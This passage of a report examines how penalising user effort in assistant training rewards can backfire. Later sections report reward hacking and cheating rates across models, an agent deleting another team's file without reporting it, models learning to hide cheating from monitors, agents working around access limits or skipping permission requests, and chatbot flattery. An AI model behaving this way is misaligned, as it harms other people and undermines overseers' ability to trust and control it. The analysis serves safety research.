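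They simulated 60 users with 60 sessions each. Users typed 193.6 tokens per session with the new assistant and 207.5 with one that wrote itself notes after each session, a difference of about 20 seconds at 40 words a minute. The two had almost the same success rate. A version that selected preferences without learning from reactions would have looked the most efficient by user tokens alone, at 188.4 per session, but 44.3% of its sessions ran out of turns, compared with 26.4% for the new assistant.

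Simulated users make a keyword score look more reliable than it would be in practice, because they keep stating their preferences. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that real people may give subtler signs or have less patience.

### Consent, privacy and missing letters

Logs of real use contain medical questions, work documents and other people's names. Liu and colleagues warn that a model trained on human dialogue may leak private information. Systems that learn over many sessions add another risk, because they build a profile of each user. Hao and colleagues say that such profiles should have the same access controls and deletion rules as the conversations they are built from.

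Researchers who pay participants can ask for consent beforehand. Suh and colleagues told people that their responses might become public, asked them not to enter personal information, and then searched the messages for names, addresses and account numbers.

These precautions also affect which tasks the data covers. Suh and colleagues chose blog posts, stories and personal statements partly because open-ended tasks, such as rewriting a private email, would have exposed too much personal information. Wu and colleagues suggested that participants writing a personal statement invent a character. A real letter to a doctor or a landlord depends on facts that only the user knows, so clarifying questions are most useful for such letters. The conversations that researchers can safely publish therefore leave out many of the cases where an assistant most needs to learn when to ask.

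WildChat probably underrepresents people with confidential work, who had good reason to refuse its offer of free access in return for sharing their logs. A simulator fitted to WildChat will imitate the users who accepted that offer.

### Using people to check the simulator

Developers can combine sources. Suh and colleagues built a simulator from logs, used it to train an assistant, and then tested the assistant with people. Paying 283 participants $10 each comes to $2,830, a small fraction of what it would cost to pay people for 10,000 training conversations.

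Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents widely in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and includes both easy and hard cases. If the agents rank in a different order with people, the simulated ranking can't be trusted.

If the reward includes effort, the check with people should also measure how long they take to read a draft or find the answer to a question, and how often they leave, because the simulator can't provide these figures. Developers could then add them to the simulator, for example by making it end 5% of conversations after an unnecessary question. For the figures to be realistic, participants must be able to stop early without losing their payment.

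## What goes wrong when an assistant is trained to save its user effort?

Even with good data on whole conversations, an assistant may learn the wrong behavior. It can raise a whole-conversation reward by saving the user work, or by lowering the measured effort while the user works as hard as before. Few experiments isolate the effect of penalizing an assistant for user effort, so some of the evidence comes from agents that developers trained in other ways.

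### Guessing instead of asking

A clarifying question always costs the user time, but its benefit affects the reward only if somebody notices when a wrong guess leads to a wrong result. Suppose the user's acceptance counts as task success. In the letter example, the average reward for drafting immediately is then:

reward for drafting = 0.90 − 0.30 × (1 − p) × (1 − u)

Here p is the chance that the first draft is right, and u is the chance that the user accepts a wrong draft without noticing the mistake. Any draft the user accepts takes 2 minutes to read and scores 0.90. If the user notices a mistake, the conversation continues like assistant A's and scores 0.60. Asking first scores 0.87.

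If users catch every mistake, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. If they miss half, the threshold falls to 80%. If they miss more than nine in ten, drafting scores higher than asking even when the assistant is certain to be wrong. Users can be this inattentive. In the Copilot study, programmers agreed with more than 90% of the answers from an assistant that was often wrong.

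When Sun and colleagues penalized an agent for asking questions, it asked fewer good questions as well as fewer bad ones, which is part of this effect. The agent still did well on its main software task, so the experiment doesn't show that users end up with worse results.

The best remedy in simulation is to judge success against the simulated user's full list of requirements, which the assistant can't see. A wrong letter that the user doesn't notice then scores −0.10 instead of 0.90. If the assistant is 80% sure and users miss half of its mistakes, drafting averages 0.77 and asking is clearly better. Real users seldom write such a list, so developers would have to contact some of them later to find out whether the letter was right.

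### Ending hard tasks early

An assistant that maximises the reward will keep working only while the extra chance of success exceeds the weight on the user's time multiplied by the extra minutes. If that weight is 0.05 per minute, ten more minutes must raise the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Giving up is sometimes right, but a weight chosen for routine letters will make the assistant abandon tax returns that the user badly wants finished.

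An assistant trained to save its user effort can learn to end the conversation too early. In Levin, Pieraccini and Eckert's date-asking system, hanging up was the best policy if the penalty for missing values was too small. Zeng and colleagues found that assistants trained with ordinary GRPO submitted their first drafts before the user could object. The assistants' reward included an effort penalty, but the experiment didn't establish that the penalty caused the early endings.

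Three changes to the formula might help. To test them, suppose a success is worth 100 minutes to the user, and the alternative to trying a task is to give up after one minute. The user would want the assistant to try a promising task that takes 20 minutes and has a 40% chance of success, because that chance is worth 40 minutes. The user would not want to spend 60 minutes on a nearly hopeless task with a 5% chance, which is worth only 5 minutes.

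| How the score charges for time | Give up | Try the promising task | Try the hopeless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 per minute | −0.05 | −0.60 | −2.95 |
| 0.05 per minute, at most 0.3 | −0.05 | +0.10 | −0.25 |
| The same capped charge, but only for successes | 0 | +0.28 | +0.035 |
| 0.01 per minute, to suit this task | −0.01 | +0.20 | −0.55 |

The original charge makes the assistant abandon both tasks. Capping it leads to the right choice in both cases, but minutes after the sixth then add nothing to the charge. If the 60-minute task had a 30% chance of success, the assistant would attempt it, even though the user would be spending an hour on a chance worth half an hour. The cap therefore protects the user least in the conversations that waste the most time. A charge that keeps rising, but more and more slowly, would still give the assistant some reason to be brief.

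Penalising effort only when an attempt succeeds causes the opposite problem. Failed attempts carry no penalty, so the assistant tries even hopeless tasks. But the rule helps in GRPO when every attempt in a group fails, because all the rewards are then zero and training no longer favours the attempt that failed fastest.

A weight suited to the task works best in this example because 0.01 per minute matches how much time the user would spend to succeed. That weight is hard to find. The assistant shouldn't choose it, because it could reduce its own penalty by classifying a task as important.

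Developers could instead count the user's own work after a failure, as in the comparison of assistants E and F. If the user would need 100 minutes to do the work alone, giving up takes 101 minutes in total. Attempting the promising task takes 20 + 0.6 × 100 = 80 minutes on average and attempting the hopeless one takes 60 + 0.95 × 100 = 155, so the assistant attempts only the first. This works for letters and tax forms, which most people can complete somehow without help, but not for a program that the user has no idea how to write.

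### Moving work to where nobody counts it

An assistant should take on some of the work its user would otherwise have to do, for example by revising a draft before showing it. Problems start when the assistant instead moves work out of the chat and into another part of the user's day, or onto another person.

Suppose a letter contains five facts that each take a minute to check. Naming a source for each adds 60 words, or 15 seconds of reading, and cuts the total checking time from five minutes to one. The user saves 3.75 minutes overall. But if the developer measures only time in the chat, the sources lower the reward by 0.0125, and the assistant learns to leave them out.

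The harm can also appear days later. In Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment, two chatbots earned almost equal ratings at first, but far more users of one later regretted their decision. The researchers trained those chatbots on ratings, not on effort, but a penalty for time spent in the chat would also miss later regret, because it measures nothing after the chat ends.

An assistant sometimes saves its user effort by leaving work for somebody else, such as the recipient of a letter who has to phone for a missing date. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a more serious example from tests by the AI safety company Gray Swan. An agent had to free up space in a cache of program files that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The person who asked would have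 got the space quickly, and only the other team would have lost time.

Following up on a random sample of conversations would reveal some of these costs, but they are hard to add directly to the reward. If developers contact one user in 50 and find that repairs later took ten minutes, that conversation has to represent 50, so the reward should subtract a penalty for 500 minutes. At 0.05 per minute, the penalty is 25 times the value of a success, and penalties this large and rare make training unstable. A better option is to train a model on the sampled conversations to predict hidden costs in the others. Developers would have to keep sampling, since the assistant could learn to exploit the model's mistakes. They must also decide whose time counts, because a survey of users won't reach the team that lost its file.

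### Passing the check without meeting the goal

An agent can also raise the success term without doing the task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker with others that Faisal reports.

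| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in the table could be due to chance. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, nearly reaching GPT-6.2 Sol's average at one end and Gemini 4 Neon's at the other. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. The scenarios test finished models, so they don't show what in a model's training made it cheat, and the results give no evidence that a penalty for using the user's effort was the cause.

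Such a charge would still make cheating more attractive, because a shortcut usually requires nothing from the user. Suppose honest work succeeds 60% of the time and takes 4 minutes of the user's attention, while a shortcut passes the check 95% of the time and takes 1 minute. With no charge, the shortcut scores 0.35 higher. With a charge of 0.05 per minute, honest work scores 0.40 and the shortcut 0.90, a lead of 0.50.

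If detected cheating counts as a failure, a monitor has to catch 37% of shortcuts before honest work earns more reward than cheating. With an effort penalty, it has to catch 53%. A developer who adds such a penalty to an existing reward may therefore also need a stricter monitor.

Cheating can greatly inflate success rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. The models passed 41.5% of attempts on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Instructions that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the warnings made four models cheat more.

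Warnings are easy to add and worth including, but developers also need to inspect what the agent did. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has a language model read an agent's full reasoning and actions and mark any step that breaks the rules or goes outside the permitted scope. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

Using a monitor's verdict as a reward can also teach a model to hide its cheating. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model penalised for reasoning openly about cheating could learn to cheat without mentioning it. Developers should therefore keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only to test the finished agent.

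### When asking permission lowers the score

In the earlier example, the agent that stopped 12 times for permission took 16 minutes of its user's time. At 0.05 per minute, those requests lower the reward by 0.8 in total, or about 0.067 each. That total is most of the value of a success.

Asking also risks a refusal. If the user refuses one request in ten and the task then fails, the average penalty for asking rises by 0.1 to 0.167. Acting without permission carries no penalty if the success check covers only the finished task. Permission requests often protect things that the check leaves out, such as other people's files or a company's reputation, so the agent has a reason to skip the requests that matter most.

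A large penalty for unauthorised actions doesn't remove the incentive to take them if they are hard to detect. With a penalty of 5 and a 1% chance of detection, the average penalty for acting without permission is 0.05, which is still less than the deduction for asking.

Agents sometimes continue when they should stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a limit on what it could access. Anthropic considers the real-world impact of the known cases minimal. There is no evidence that training on interaction cost was involved, but penalising an agent for interrupting its user could encourage the same kind of behaviour.

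Microsoft takes a different approach in a draft code of conduct for its models, under which no amount of saved time could outweigh human control. The draft ranks human control above finishing a task, and a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code is meant to guide model development in 2027 and beyond. Microsoft hadn't yet used the draft in training, so nobody knows how well models would follow it.

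An ordinary weight in a whole-conversation reward can't enforce such a ranking, because enough saved minutes will outweigh any fixed penalty. Developers can get closer by not counting permission requests as user effort. But if no permission request counts, an agent can keep ordinary questions from counting by rewording them as permission requests, such as "May I use a formal tone?" Users who face dozens of requests may also start approving them without reading.

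A narrower exemption should work better. The developer or user lists the actions that need approval, such as deleting files, making payments or contacting someone, and the score penalizes all other interruptions. If the user refuses an action and the agent stops, the developer should count the conversation as a success or leave it out of training, because otherwise the agent would be penalized for obeying.

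The exempt requests still take the user's time, so developers should record that time separately and reduce it by other means. They can batch the requests or have the agent work on a copy of the files, where mistakes are easy to undo.

For the most serious actions, ordinary software can enforce the rule whatever the agent has learned. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

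### Tasks in which the effort is the point

Some effort is useful to the user, though this report has so far treated it as something to avoid. A student who asks for help with an equation needs to do some of the work, and a person about to sign a contract ought to read it. In *Better Slow than Sorry* (2025), İnan and colleagues use the term "positive friction" for deliberate slowdowns, in which the assistant pauses, asks a question or reveals an assumption when the user would benefit from thinking again.

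İnan and colleagues had experts label such moments in existing dialogues and also ran simulated conversations. Their results suggest that friction helps a system identify the user's goals and complete more tasks. The whole-conversation reward already accounts for this benefit, because a higher success rate can outweigh the extra time. But if the benefit is what the user learns, a check on the finished homework doesn't measure it.

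Randomised trials of AI tutors show how much the results can vary:

| Trial | Result |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, June 2026: eight weeks of teacher-led use in Sierra Leone | Maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
| Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026: Khan Academy with an AI tutor in 18 Tennessee middle schools | Small gains, similar to those without the tutor |
| Liu and colleagues, October 2026: access to a tutor in courses with 30 instructors at a US university | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

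If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th, and a loss of 0.37 moves the same student to about the 36th. The figures aren't directly comparable, since one trial measured maths scores and another measured course grades. The Tennessee students rarely used the tutor, so that trial is weak evidence of what regular use would do.

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...*, Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away*, and Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* all lack a comparison between a tutor that saves effort and one that demands it. The lower university grades are consistent with students letting the tutor do their thinking, but they don't prove it.

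An older experiment addresses the question more directly. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students either an ordinary chatbot, one designed to give hints instead of answers, or no AI. During practice, the ordinary chatbot improved results by 48% and the hint-giving version by 127%. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without it, a loss that a developer could not have seen in the practice results. The hint-giving version largely avoided this loss.

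Even if success is defined as the result of a later test without the assistant, the penalty for time may still favor a tutor that teaches less. Suppose one tutor gives answers, takes 10 minutes and leads to a test score of 30%, while another makes the student work, takes 30 minutes and leads to 70%. If 0.05 is subtracted from the test score for each minute, the first tutor gets −0.2 and the second −0.8. The second tutor scores higher only if the penalty is below 0.02 per minute, so the developer has to change both the success measure and the penalty.

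Setting the weight to zero would also be a mistake, because students can waste time on confusing explanations or slow software. A tutor that teaches the same material in 20 minutes instead of 30 is better. Ideally the score would penalize wasted effort but not useful practice. However, a log shows the same pause whether a student is thinking hard or lost.

Similar problems arise outside school. In the Collaborative Gym sessions, longer conversations were associated with better writing about research but worse charts. The same person may want to learn one day and just need the result another, so users could tell the assistant which they want.

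### Rewarding long or pleasing conversations

A developer who worries that an assistant saves its users too much effort might be tempted to reward longer conversations. Irvine and colleagues did this in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), a study of an app for chatting with AI characters. They trained a reward model on users' behaviour, had the chatbot write several candidate responses, and used the reward model to reject those least likely to keep people engaged. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the average conversation became up to 70% longer, and the share of users who came back rose by more than 30%.

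Longer conversations may be better for people who chat for fun. For someone who needs a letter, though, rewarding length favours assistant A, whose user stays for three drafts, over assistant B, whose user leaves after one. Irvine and colleagues show that developers can train for longer conversations, but they didn't measure whether users were glad to have spent the extra time.

Rewarding responses that people like causes a different problem. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert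 testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because it did well in standard evaluations and in trials with users.

Penalising user effort might shorten conversations with an engaging chatbot, but it wouldn't prevent flattery. Suppose a user shows the assistant a flawed business plan. "This looks ready to send" takes about a second to read, and the conversation ends with a satisfied user. An honest criticism takes 30 seconds to read and may lead to an hour of revision. The penalty for effort and the reward for pleasing responses both favour the flattering answer. The honest answer can score higher only if the scoring also measures whether the plan is good.

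Later that year, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it judges the product less by time spent or clicks than by whether people got done what they came to do. That criterion is close to the task success term in the whole-conversation reward. OpenAI also looks at whether people return, which is harder to interpret. Someone may come back the next day because the letter was good, or because its recipient found a mistake in it.
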